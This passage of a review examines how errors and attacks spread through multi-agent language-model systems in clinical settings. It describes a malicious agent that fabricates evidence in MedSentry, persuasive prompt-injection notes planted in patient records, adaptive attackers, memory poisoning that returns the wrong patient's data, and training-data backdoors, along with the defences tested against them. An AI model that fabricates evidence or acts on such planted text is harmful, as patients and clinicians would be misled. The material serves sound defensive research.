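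REPA then multiplies the maps along each path from the planted error to the final output and adds the paths together. For a chain of three agents, the predicted change is

R₃·I₃·R₂·I₂·R₁·I₁·z

where z is the measured size of the planted error, I is an input map and R is a response map. The calculation runs from right to left. If agents exchange messages for several rounds, each turn counts as a separate step.

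When a chain branches, the contributions of the separate paths are added together. In an invented example with one kind of error, a fourth agent in the fracture network reads the outputs of B and C. Agent A passes on 0.8 of a planted change, B passes on 0.5 of what it receives, and C passes on 0.9. The fourth agent gives B's output a weight of 0.6 and C's a weight of 0.4, and passes on all of the result. The path through B contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the path through C contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.29, so about 53% of the original change reaches the end.

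Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen language models and six ways of connecting agents, including a chain, a vote and a debate. Most tests used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers scored the predictions by rank correlation, which equals 1 if the predicted and measured effects fall in exactly the same order. REPA averaged 0.84. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted error and ignores the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

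REPA was much less accurate about the size of the effects. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. On questions about photosynthesis, it ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its predictions of their size were off by an average of 0.39. A designer could use REPA to compare two networks, but not to forecast how often either will fail. Yu and colleagues note that the scores measure the response to a planted error, not the probability of failure.

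False facts in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while false facts in a single agent's input lowered it by roughly 2 to 4 points. If hospital agents behave similarly, an error in a record that they all read could do far more damage than one in a single hand-off.

Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose which agent should receive documents retrieved for the question. Giving the documents to the chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Giving them to every agent used far more tokens and was not consistently better. However, the questions in this test contained no planted errors. The researchers also did not try giving the documents to a randomly chosen agent, so much of the gain may come from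 having the documents rather than from REPA's choice of agent.

A repair experiment is better evidence that REPA chooses well. The researchers disabled some of the agents and then restored the instructions of just one. When a diagnostic version of REPA chose which agent to restore, accuracy rose from 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%. Random choice gave lower accuracy.

None of these tests involved a clinical workflow, a mixture of different models or a network that changes its connections during a task. The results also depend on the observer, whose scores agreed well with a reference for false facts (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well for hallucinations (0.60). That reference came from two other language models, not from people. The main predictions used an older scoring method that this check did not cover, in which the observer had access to information about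 the planted error, with instructions to ignore it.

### When a judge counts a correction as an error

A language model used as a judge can make agents look worse than they are. A June 2026 preprint reported that the hallucination rate in a team of agents rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when every agent could read its teammates' full outputs. It described the rise as contamination, the spread of one agent's wrong information to the others. The revised version of the preprint, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), withdraws the claim.

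The three agents planning the trip were a planner, a booking agent and an adviser on matters such as the weather. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. A judge checked the outputs against six facts and flagged any statement that conflicted with them. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task called for Barcelona, the judge could flag the mention of Lisbon, even though the planner had caught the mistake.

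The June runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so Rodrigues re-scored the full outputs of a later version of the experiment. There, the original judge had found a rise of 26.5 percentage points when agents shared their outputs. Three new judges, language models from three companies, recorded whether each output asserted a wrong value as its own or attributed it to another source. The two rates add up to the rate of mentions:

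mentioned = asserted + attributed

Mentions of wrong values rose by 20.0 points when the agents shared their outputs. Assertions of these values fell by 2.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.6 to a rise of 0.4, so there was no clear change. Of the 50 outputs in which the planner or adviser could have adopted the wrong city, 49 only attributed it to another source and one gave the correct city.

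A mistake like this would badly distort the estimate for a chain. Counting mentions gives an adoption rate of 98% for the wrong city, while counting assertions gives zero. With e = 2%, the simple model predicts that the fifth output will be wrong in 9.2% of cases at the first rate and 2.0% at the second.

The correction has weaknesses. No person has yet checked the new labels, and the main comparison includes only ten trials with full sharing. In a later experiment with 40 trials in each group, assertions of wrong values fell by 5.1 points if two judges had to agree, but rose by 1.6 points if one was enough. With Llama models as the agents, two of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong city. Some errors may therefore have spread, but far fewer than the original claim implied. The agents were also told to point out discrepancies, although sharing still led them to attribute more wrong values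 after Rodrigues removed those instructions.

In a hospital, the same kind of judge could penalise a checking agent for writing that the note lists nifedipine but the pharmacy never dispensed it. A manager who chose agents by this score would favour those that did not report such disagreements. Judges can also miss real errors, as they did in Gurram's experiment. Rodrigues recommends reporting asserted and attributed errors separately, testing the judge on outputs known to assert wrong values, and having people label a sample.

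## Whether additional agents and connections stop an error

In the chains above, each agent reads only the output before it. A hospital could instead give several agents the same question and act on the majority answer. If two more agents read the same X-ray as agent A and only agent A wrongly answered "simple", the other two would outvote it. This approach, which engineers call redundancy, is still uncommon in clinical AI. According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, 9% of studies of clinical multi-agent systems used voting, while 45% used pipelines and 36% used a supervising agent.

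### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two agents err or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors have a shared cause, such as a poorly positioned X-ray that all three misread in the same way. In 5% of cases, the shared cause makes every agent wrong and the vote cannot help. In the other 95%, each agent errs independently with probability q. Each agent must still be wrong in 10% of cases overall, so 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, which gives q = 5.3%. The probability of a wrong majority is then

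0.05 + 0.95 × (3q²(1 − q) + q³) = 0.058

or 5.8%. (Rounding q to 5% gives 5.7%.) The same method gives the other figures in this table, in which every agent is wrong 10% of the time.

| Share of each agent's errors with a common cause | Wrong majority, three agents | Wrong majority, five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 75% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

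Adding agents to a vote removes only the errors they make independently. If each agent is wrong in 10% of cases and half of those errors have a common cause, a hundred agents voting together would still be wrong in 5% of cases.

Agreement is also less informative when errors share a cause. If three agents err independently, a unanimous answer is wrong about 1 time in 730. If half of their errors have a common cause, it is wrong about 1 time in 17, slightly more often than when the vote is split. A doctor who sees three agents agree could not tell which situation applies.

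Voting also helps only when agents are right more often than they are wrong. If three independent agents each err 60% of the time on a difficult type of case, the majority errs 65% of the time. Agents with an average error rate of 10% can still err this often on some types of case.

All these figures are for agents that answer separately. If they read one another's answers first, as in a debate, one agent can persuade the others.

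### One malicious agent among five

Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025; not the group that ran OrchestraBench) tested in *MedSentry* what happens when one agent in a medical discussion tries to mislead the rest. They compared four ways of connecting five GPT-4o-based agents: in layers, through a shared pool, under a central leader and in a decentralised network. In the attacked runs, they replaced one agent at random with a malicious one that invented citations, fabricated evidence and falsely claimed that other professionals agreed with it.

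The test used 5,000 prompts in 25 categories, covering medication misuse, dangerous advice, fraud, risks to vulnerable groups and scientific misinformation. Three doctors chose the topics. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote candidate prompts, and a panel of physicians kept half of them. The two models then reworded the prompts to make the harmful intent less obvious. Another language model scored the networks' responses from 0 to 90 against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, with separate scores for the first 100 tokens and the whole response.

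| Topology | Fall in score, first 100 tokens | Fall in score, whole response | Share of the loss recovered by isolating the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2.6% | 2.7% | about two-thirds |
| Layers | 3.2% | 4.5% | about a third |
| Central leader | 6.0% | 3.6% | about 70% |
| Shared pool | 8.7% | 9.6% | about three-quarters |

The 3.6% fall for the central leader is probably too low. The paper also gives separate scores for the prompts from each model, and their averages give a fall of 5.0%.

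Chen and colleagues attribute the decentralised network's resilience to redundancy and isolation, and the shared pool's weakness to its open exchange of information. In their tests, a single agent with no attacker averaged 74.0 for whole responses. With a malicious member present, adding four agents still raised the score to 80.6 in the decentralised network but lowered it to 68.9 in the shared pool.

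More rounds of debate made the attack more damaging in some networks. Under a central leader, the score for whole responses fell by 3.6% after one round and by 18.7% after three. The decentralised network's losses stayed at 2% to 3%. In the shared pool, the damage peaked in the second round, when the score for the first 100 tokens fell by 13.8%.

Adding agents generally reduced the damage. In the shared pool, the score for the first 100 tokens fell by 13.2% with three agents and by 8.8% with six. But both groups had only one attacker, so its share of the group dropped from a third to a sixth. Some of the improvement may come from this dilution rather than from agents correcting one another.

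The defence was an extra "enforcement agent", which gave each agent a ten-question screen adapted from personality tests for traits such as psychopathy and manipulativeness. It then monitored the agents with high scores and isolated any that fabricated data, used coercive language or broke ethical rules. In the shared pool, it removed an isolated agent's write access and deleted that agent's earlier contributions. Under a central leader, it blocked the agent's messages to the leader.

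Isolation recovered most of the loss in three of the networks but only about a third in the layered one. (The paper gives the shared pool's defended score as 76.0, but the 7.4% gain it reports implies 74.2, which the table uses.) The defence suits this attack unusually well because it relies on a personality test, and the researchers had instructed the malicious agent to behave like a dark personality. An honest agent that misreads an X-ray would not be expected to fail that test.

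The ranking of the topologies is also less certain than it looks in the table. The judge read the whole discussion in the decentralised network and the shared pool, but only the final summary or verdict in the other two. In the shared pool, the attacker's own messages could therefore lower the score even if no other agent believed them. This makes comparisons with the other two topologies unreliable, though it can't explain the gap between the shared pool and the decentralised network, since the judge read everything in both. Many of the differences are only a few points on a scale that a language model applied, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The scores also measure how ethical a response was, not whether a patient received the right diagnosis.

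### Why hierarchies did better in other experiments

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that hierarchical multi-agent systems were the most resilient to a faulty agent. They tested six existing systems, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, arithmetic, translation and comparing chatbot answers. In each run, they made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

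Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems where agents talk as equals, and 23.7% in linear chains. But the paper's conclusion reports drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems under the two kinds of fault, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did well because a senior agent could compare several attempts at the same task. In one of the linear systems, one agent wrote a program and another tested it, so the tester had only one attempt to examine. If this explanation is right, a supervisor that only passes on one subordinate's work would offer little protection.

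The faulty agent was usually a subordinate, but corrupting the agent that assigned the work did more damage. In one system, programming accuracy was 25.3% when the assigning agent was corrupted and 29.3% when a subordinate was. In another, the figures were 22.0% and 26.8%. One possible reason is that a subordinate may not check whether the task it was given is itself wrong.

Two simple defences worked well on programming tasks. In a linear team of three agents, accuracy was 76.2% without a fault and 43.3% when the coding agent had faulty instructions. Telling every agent to challenge the messages it received raised accuracy to 70.7%. Adding an inspector agent to review and correct all messages raised it to 74.4%. Using both defences raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

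These gains are much larger and more consistent than those from the checklist that Zhan and colleagues gave to agents in a simulated record system, probably because another agent can find a bug by reading the code alone. An inspector between agents A and B would need to see the X-ray to check whether the fracture is "simple".

Even with code, agents could trust a confident statement over the evidence. In one example, they found an error in some code but accepted the same code when a comment claimed the bug had already been fixed. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems. Obvious errors sometimes led to better code, because when an agent asked for a correction, the new version could also fix an older mistake.

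In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, without planting any errors. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and architecture, giving each an equal computing budget. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, office work, programming and planning in the game Minecraft. They report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinated them.

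These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent, not 17 times. The software also joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the result provides little evidence about whether redundancy stops errors.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses a simpler case in which n agents each do a separate part of a job, and the job fails if any error survives. If the errors are independent, the team, like a chain without correction, fails at most n times as often as one agent. A team of five agents that each err in 2% of cases fails in 9.6% of cases, 4.8 times as often as a single agent. If a central agent caught three-quarters of the errors, the team's failure rate would fall to about 2.5%.

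Dividing a job among agents therefore creates more chances for error, but agents have more chances to catch one if they all answer the same question. The paper cites 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its limit, but these figures measure extra computing work, so they cannot confirm a limit on failure rates.

Central coordination did not always complete the most tasks. On financial analysis, a centrally coordinated team did 80.8% better than a single agent, and a decentralised team did 74.5% better. On web research, the decentralised team gained 9.2% and the central one 0.2%. In Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, because the steps had to be done in order and dividing them only added messages. Extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*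 (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the group's later article in Nature Machine Intelligence, takes its title from this limit.

The three experiments differ in most of the respects that could affect the ranking:

| Study | Fault | Task | Measure | Most resilient design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One agent that lies | Harmful medical requests | Ethics score from an AI judge | Decentralised |
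| Huang and colleagues | One faulty agent, usually a junior one | Programming, arithmetic, translation, comparing answers | Quality of the final result | Hierarchical |
| Kim and colleagues | The agents' own mistakes | Research, office work, planning, programming | Extra work from failed coordination | Central coordination |

Systems with similar design names can also be built differently. One of Huang and colleagues' two flat systems had only two agents, and the other was a single model playing two to five roles. In a two-agent system, the sound agent cannot outvote the faulty one, whereas the decentralised network in MedSentry had four honest agents to one attacker.

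The type of fault probably matters as well. If the fault is a bug, a leader with two versions of a program can compare them and choose the better one, but a malicious agent can keep producing false evidence until the leader accepts it. This may be why the centrally led network in MedSentry deteriorated over three rounds. Nobody has tested all these designs against both kinds of fault on the same clinical task, so a hospital has no good basis for calling one topology the safest.

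### What extra agents add in clinical tasks

Dividing the work can prevent errors even if the agents never check one another. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of handling batches of 5 to 80 tasks at Mount Sinai in New York, which included finding research abstracts, extracting details from discharge notes and calculating doses. Either a single agent received the entire batch, or an orchestrator gave each task to a separate worker agent with one tool.

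With five tasks, the team was right in 90.6% of cases and the single agent in 73.1%. With 80 tasks, accuracy fell to 65.3% for the team and 16.6% for the single agent. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models, stayed at 91.4% in the team but fell to 33.9% alone. At that load, the single agent also used about 65 times as many tokens as the team, because it had to process the whole batch repeatedly. With two of the other models, many of the single agent's large batches failed before producing an answer, so part of the gap may reflect crashes rather than wrong answers.

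Klang and colleagues think the team did better because each worker saw only the text it needed. In the chain formula, this means a lower rate of new errors, e. No worker used another worker's output, so a wrong dose stayed in one answer and the experiment could not measure the adoption rate, a. The team may therefore have been more reliable partly because it had so few connections, an advantage it would lose if the dosing worker relied on details from the extraction worker.

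Agents that depend on one another need to work well together as well as individually. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested multi-agent systems on 2,400 real cases of four abdominal diseases, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. It split diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and choosing between possible diseases. A network built from the best component for each step gathered information with 85.5% accuracy but made the correct diagnosis in only 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for one of the other multi-agent systems. A hospital that buys the best-rated agent for each step could therefore get a worse network.

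Other clinical comparisons show limited benefits from adding agents. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found that agent systems brought modest gains but used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long. Safeguards inside the agents filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations, but hallucinations remained common. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites another medical benchmark in which teams of agents did not consistently beat advanced single models.

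The content of an agent's instructions can matter as much as the number of agents. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested whether language models could spot the warning signs that a headache has a dangerous cause. When prompted with simple questions, a team of agents was not reliably better than a single model. Teams whose prompts included clinical guidelines scored highest with every model.

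The best results for cross-checking come from radiology. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that single agents hallucinated in 8% to 15% of outputs, and that the rate fell close to zero when agents verified one another and looked up reference material. However, these experiments used synthetic or curated cases. The reference material may also account for much of the gain, because it gave the agents evidence from outside the original output.

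### When two checks read the same image

The main objection to redundancy is common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes several components fail together. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a system that decides whether a photograph of a skin lesion shows cancer.

The system produces two answers. A search tool finds the five most similar photographs in a reference collection and takes the majority diagnosis. A language model that can read images then examines the photograph and the tool's results and makes its own diagnosis. Because the model has seen the tool's results, a match between the two answers is not independent confirmation.

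The researchers added faint text to each photograph of a lesion. The text contradicted the correct diagnosis, for example "benign lesion, no malignancy" on a photograph of a cancer. They then sorted the results into five categories.

| Search tool | Language model | Probability | Would comparing the answers reveal an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | p1 | There is no error |
| Wrong | Right | p2 | Yes |
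| Right | Wrong | p3 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | p4a | No |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | p4b | Yes, but this cannot happen with only two possible answers |

If the only choices are cancer and not cancer, two wrong answers must be the same, so p4b is zero. At least one component is wrong with probability p2 + p3 + p4a. The answers differ with probability p2 + p3. The share of faulty cases that a comparison can detect, known as its recall, is therefore

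recall = (p2 + p3) / (p2 + p3 + p4a)

No check that relies only on comparing the two answers can do better.

The order in which the software cropped and shrank the photograph had a large effect on this limit. If the search tool used the full photograph, the software first shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. In the researchers' example, the planted text was then only 2.6 pixels high, too small for the tool to read reliably. If the software cropped the photograph to the lesion first, the text was 9.1 pixels high and the tool could read it.

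When the photograph was cropped first, both components were wrong in 55% of all cases, compared with 35% when the full photograph was used. These were 71% and 43% of the cases in which at least one component was wrong, so comparing the two components' outputs could catch at most 29% and 57% of faulty cases, respectively. With the full photograph, the language model alone was wrong in 38% of all cases and the tool alone in about 8%.

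Cropping made many more of the errors impossible to detect by comparison, although it did not increase the share of cases with an error, which was about 80% in both versions. A hospital would not have found this problem by testing on unaltered photographs, where the two versions were almost equally accurate.

The extra components also made the attack more damaging. Paul and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cancers and on other lesions. The planted text lowered the balanced accuracy of a language model working alone from 74.1% to 38.4%, a fall of 35.7 points. The full system fell by 49.6 points when it searched with the whole photograph and by 52.5 when it cropped the photograph first, which are 1.39 and 1.47 times the fall for the language model alone. On unaltered photographs, the full system was slightly more accurate than the language model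 alone.

Blurred or heavily compressed photographs produced no clear amplification. The estimated factor was 1.17 in both versions, but the confidence intervals ran from 0.88 to about 1.5. The evidence of a strong common-mode failure therefore concerns planted text. Text can also mislead when nobody intends an attack, as it did in a study of real pathology images cited by Paul and colleagues.

The components agreed partly because they shared an image and partly because the language model also read the search results, so the tool could pass its error on. Removing the search results from the model's input reduced joint errors in the crop-first version from 55% to 38% of cases. An agent asked for a second opinion would be more independent if it did not see the first one, but here the shared image was still enough to mislead both components in the remaining 38% of cases.

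Paul and colleagues also tried a practical check. If the two answers differed or the image had unusual features, the system queried the language model again without the search results, and gave no answer if the model was inconsistent. In the full-photograph version, this reduced confident wrong answers from 38% to 16%, while the system still answered 82% of cases. In the crop-first version, it reduced them only from 44% to 40%. A separate text detector caught 87% of the joint errors in that version, but it would not catch a fault that wasn't text.

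The effect of cropping depended on where the text was. Text at the edge of the photograph caused joint errors in at most 9% of cases in either version, because cropping removed it and shrinking made it unreadable. Cropping also increased joint errors on photographs from a hospital in Argentina, from 31% to 49%. The experiment used 344 test photographs from 206 patients and two language models, both small by current standards. A system that chose between specific diagnoses could in principle reveal more joint errors, because two wrong answers could then differ, but the researchers did not test one.

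Engineers were studying this problem by the mid-1980s. Paul and colleagues cite two papers from that time that examine whether programs fail independently when several do the same job, an arrangement called multiversion software. In a hospital, the input that agents share could be an X-ray, a laboratory result or the scribe's note that lists nifedipine.

### When the agents share a model

Agents that run on the same language model can also fail together, even if they read different records. Researchers call dependence on one model, or a few similar ones, a monoculture. Huang and colleagues note that most current multi-agent systems use one model for all their agents. Every agent in MedSentry ran on GPT-4o by default, so the experts in a discussion were the same model with different instructions.

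Paul and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Clusmann and colleagues tested whether a second copy of a model could supervise the first. The images contained planted text, as in the dermatology experiment. The supervisor did not solve the problem for three of the four models. It received the same image as the first copy and had the same weaknesses, so the study cannot separate the effect of a shared model from that of a shared input.

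Running a model several times and taking the majority answer can correct random errors, but not errors the model makes consistently. In the dermatology experiment, the researchers ran the system five times on each photograph, with some randomness in the model's responses. In the crop-first version with planted text, at least four of the five runs gave the same wrong answer in 44% of cases, so a majority vote would also have been wrong in those cases.

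Using different models may help less than it seems. Paul and colleagues tested three image encoders, the programs that turn a photograph into numbers for the search tool. The planted text shifted all three towards its own meaning, including the two designed for medical images. Both language models also gave more confident wrong answers, 40% of the time for one and 48% for the other with cropping first. The encoders all match images with text by the same general method, so they were not three independent checks.

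None of these experiments measured how often leading language models from different companies make the same mistake on the same patient. That rate determines which row of the voting table applies. A hospital could estimate it by testing two models on cases with known answers and counting how often both are wrong. If each model errs in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about 1%. If both are wrong in about 5%, roughly half of their errors have a common cause, and a vote among three such models would be wrong in 5.8% of cases instead of 2.8%.

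## How an attacker can introduce an error

An attacker can mislead several agents at once by planting false information where they will read it, much as a poorly positioned X-ray can mislead them by accident. The attacker doesn't need to break into the agents or even know how many there are.

Information enters a hospital network at many points, and people with quite ordinary access can reach most of them.

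| Point of entry | Who could reach it | Which agents would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record | Staff who write notes, outside systems that send notes, patients whose words a scribe records | Every agent that consults that patient's record |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can write or edit a source that the agents search | Agents that retrieve the document, whoever the patient is |
| Images | Anyone who handles the image before an agent sees it | Every agent that views the image |
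| Connected tools | The tool's supplier, or an attacker who takes over or imitates the tool | Agents that call the tool, and those downstream |
| Stored memory | Any user whose requests the agent remembers | The same agent in later sessions, for all users if they share the memory |
| Training data | Staff who collect or label data, or the model's supplier | Every agent that runs on the model |
| Federated learning (joint training by several hospitals) | A participating hospital, or an attacker inside it | Agents at all the participating hospitals |
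| A compromised agent | An attacker who controls one agent, possibly in another organisation | Agents that read its outputs |

Staff already have much of this access through their jobs. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the insiders who could tamper with training data without special privileges. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) points out that progress notes contain text copied from other systems, and that agents also retrieve documents from outside the record. An outside attacker who controls one of those sources can introduce an error without logging in to the hospital's own systems.

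If an agent chooses its own tools, an attacker can offer it a false one. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o and Gemini Pro received 106 requests to book flights and chose a booking agent by its description. The models chose an agent with a positive description over one with a negative description about 98% of the time. When the two descriptions were closer in tone, they still chose the more positive one in 84% of cases. The models are old and the task was not clinical, but an attacker can write any description for a false tool. A hospital can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which tools an agent may call.

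### Planted text in a patient's record

Sakib and colleagues tested whether a group of medical agents would catch planted text that misleads a single model. They used two published systems, MDAgents and MedAgents. MDAgents rates the complexity of a case and then gives it to one clinician agent, a team or several teams. In MedAgents, specialist agents discuss the case until they agree. For comparison, a single model answered the same questions in one step. They ran the tests on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, though MedAgents used only Qwen.

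The main test used 591 exam questions from MedQA. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and ended the case description with a passage arguing for it. They repeated this with eight kinds of passage. Two gave the model an instruction, and the other six used persuasion, for instance by attributing the wrong answer to a group of specialists. An attack counted as successful if the system answered correctly without the passage but gave the attacker's answer with it.

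With Qwen, the attack succeeded in 26.8% of cases against MDAgents and 28.7% against the single model. With Llama, it succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). The attack succeeded less often against MedAgents than against the single model, but still in about one case in five.

Discussion did not reliably help because every agent read the same planted text, a common-mode failure like the one with the altered skin photographs. When Llama ran MDAgents, most members of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without planted text. With planted text, they did so in almost two-thirds of records, and the answer was nearly always the attacker's. The honest agents in MedSentry were in a better position because the attack came from a single agent and their own input was clean. With Qwen, MDAgents and the single model did about equally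 well, perhaps partly because MDAgents gives some cases to one agent, without any discussion.

The attack's success also depended on the type of passage. Llama-based MDAgents followed the two passages that gave instructions in at least 97% of cases, but these are the easiest to detect. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that looks for planted instructions, blocked both but had no effect on the six persuasive passages, which resemble ordinary clinical notes. Even with the best existing defence against it, the passage citing a specialist consensus succeeded against MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. In one example, this kind of note changed the recommendation for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive treatment with zidovudine to reassurance.

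### Checking judgements against the patient's findings

The models could often recognise the planted text as unsupported if they considered it separately. When Sakib and colleagues asked a model to compare the text with the patient's findings, it rejected the text in 84% to 89% of the records in which it had previously followed it. Their defence uses this ability. It runs after the system has given its first answer:

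1. A small language model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a clinical judgement, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction.
2. A larger model looks for any judgement that supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If there is none, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks every judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
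4. The software removes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

In the newborn's case, the record also said that a detectable viral load put the baby at high risk. That judgement passed the check, the planted note failed, and MDAgents went back to recommending zidovudine. Without the first step, planted text could serve as evidence for itself, and the specialist-consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

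The table shows the results on MedQA. PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove planted text, was the best of the seven existing defences.

| System | Attack success, no defence | With PromptArmor | With the new defence | Accuracy on clean cases, without and with the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 90.9%, 90.5% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 89.3%, 89.0% |
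| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 90.4%, 90.0% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 83.2%, 82.9% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% | 81.4%, 81.2% |

The defence used about 8,000 tokens per record, which costs roughly $2 per 1,000 records at public prices. Real charts would cost more because they are much longer than exam questions and the first step processes every sentence separately.

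It was less effective when the systems wrote free-text advice. In a test with unsafe recommendations planted in retrieved documents, the share of harmful answers from MDAgents fell from 26.5% to 14.1% with Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama.

The defence can also remove correct judgements. When the researchers added a true note supporting the right answer, the accuracy of Qwen-based MDAgents on MedQA rose from 89% to 98%, but the defence lowered it to 93%. On the hardest set of questions, true notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut it to 52%. The checking model removes what it cannot confirm, so most of the losses occur on questions it can't answer itself. In a hospital, those might be the cases where a doctor had asked for a specialist's opinion.

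A persistent attacker succeeded much more often than the table suggests. In a test on 100 MedQA questions with Qwen, an attacking model could see the system's answer and rewrite its passage up to five times. It succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. Passages aimed at specific steps of the defence, but written without seeing the answer, succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. An outsider who plants a note may never see what the agents decide, but a member of staff often could.

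OpenAI has also found that fixed tests are not enough. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored near the maximum on common robustness tests, so it trained a model to search for new attacks. OpenAI's earlier models were highly vulnerable to this attacker. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports the company's view that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection completely.

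The defence does not protect against an attacker who falsifies the findings themselves, because it accepts every finding as true. Suppose someone changes a normal potassium result to a low one. The checking model could then approve a recommendation for a potassium supplement and remove a doctor's correct note that the patient doesn't need one. Sakib and colleagues say that such changes must be checked at the source of the data, which here would be the laboratory's system.

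### False entries in an agent's memory

Some agents store earlier requests and consult them when a similar one arrives. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the memory of an agent that answers questions about health records. All staff shared this memory, so one user's entry could change the answer another user received. With only ordinary access, the attacker could not edit the memory directly but could ask questions that led the agent to store a false link between two patients' identification numbers.

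When the memory was otherwise empty, the attack made GPT-4o-mini return the wrong patient's data in 62% of attempts. When it held six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient, the success rate fell to about 7%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 53% to zero. The agent retrieved the stored entries whose wording was closest to the new question, and with GPT-4o-mini the genuine entries often displaced the false one. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that an earlier form of the attack succeeded in 76.8% of attempts on average. However, Sunil and colleagues argue that tests with little existing memory exaggerate the danger.

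The evidence comes from only two small, older models and one pair of patients. The protection also depends on the memory already holding genuine entries about the patient, and someone admitted an hour ago might have none.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that teach the model to make a particular mistake whenever a trigger appears, such as a visual mark or a certain phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so tests on ordinary cases may not reveal the problem.

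Abtahi's analysis combines a review of 41 security studies with eight hypothetical attacks on health care systems. In the reviewed experiments, 100 to 500 poisoned examples were enough to produce the intended mistake in at least 60% of the cases that contained the trigger. Abtahi also reports that success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. If so, 250 poisoned images could corrupt a model trained on a million, despite being only 0.025% of the total.

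Most of these experiments were laboratory tests outside medicine, often using general collections of text or everyday photographs. The language models had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than many models now in use. Some citations also fit their claims poorly. For example, Abtahi cites a 2018 paper for the success rate on vision transformers, a type of image model introduced in 2020, though an appendix lists further studies.

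The explanation for the result is also incomplete. Abtahi argues that three to five passes through the data expose a model to 250 poisoned examples a total of 750 to 1,250 times. But each clean example is repeated just as often, so repetition alone can't explain why adding clean data would not help. A more likely reason is that clean data rarely contain the trigger, so they teach the model little about how to respond to it.

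The eight scenarios are threat models, not records of real attacks. Abtahi has medium confidence in five of them, meaning that similar studies in related fields support them, and low confidence in the other three. Experts estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years, but nobody has measured this in a hospital.

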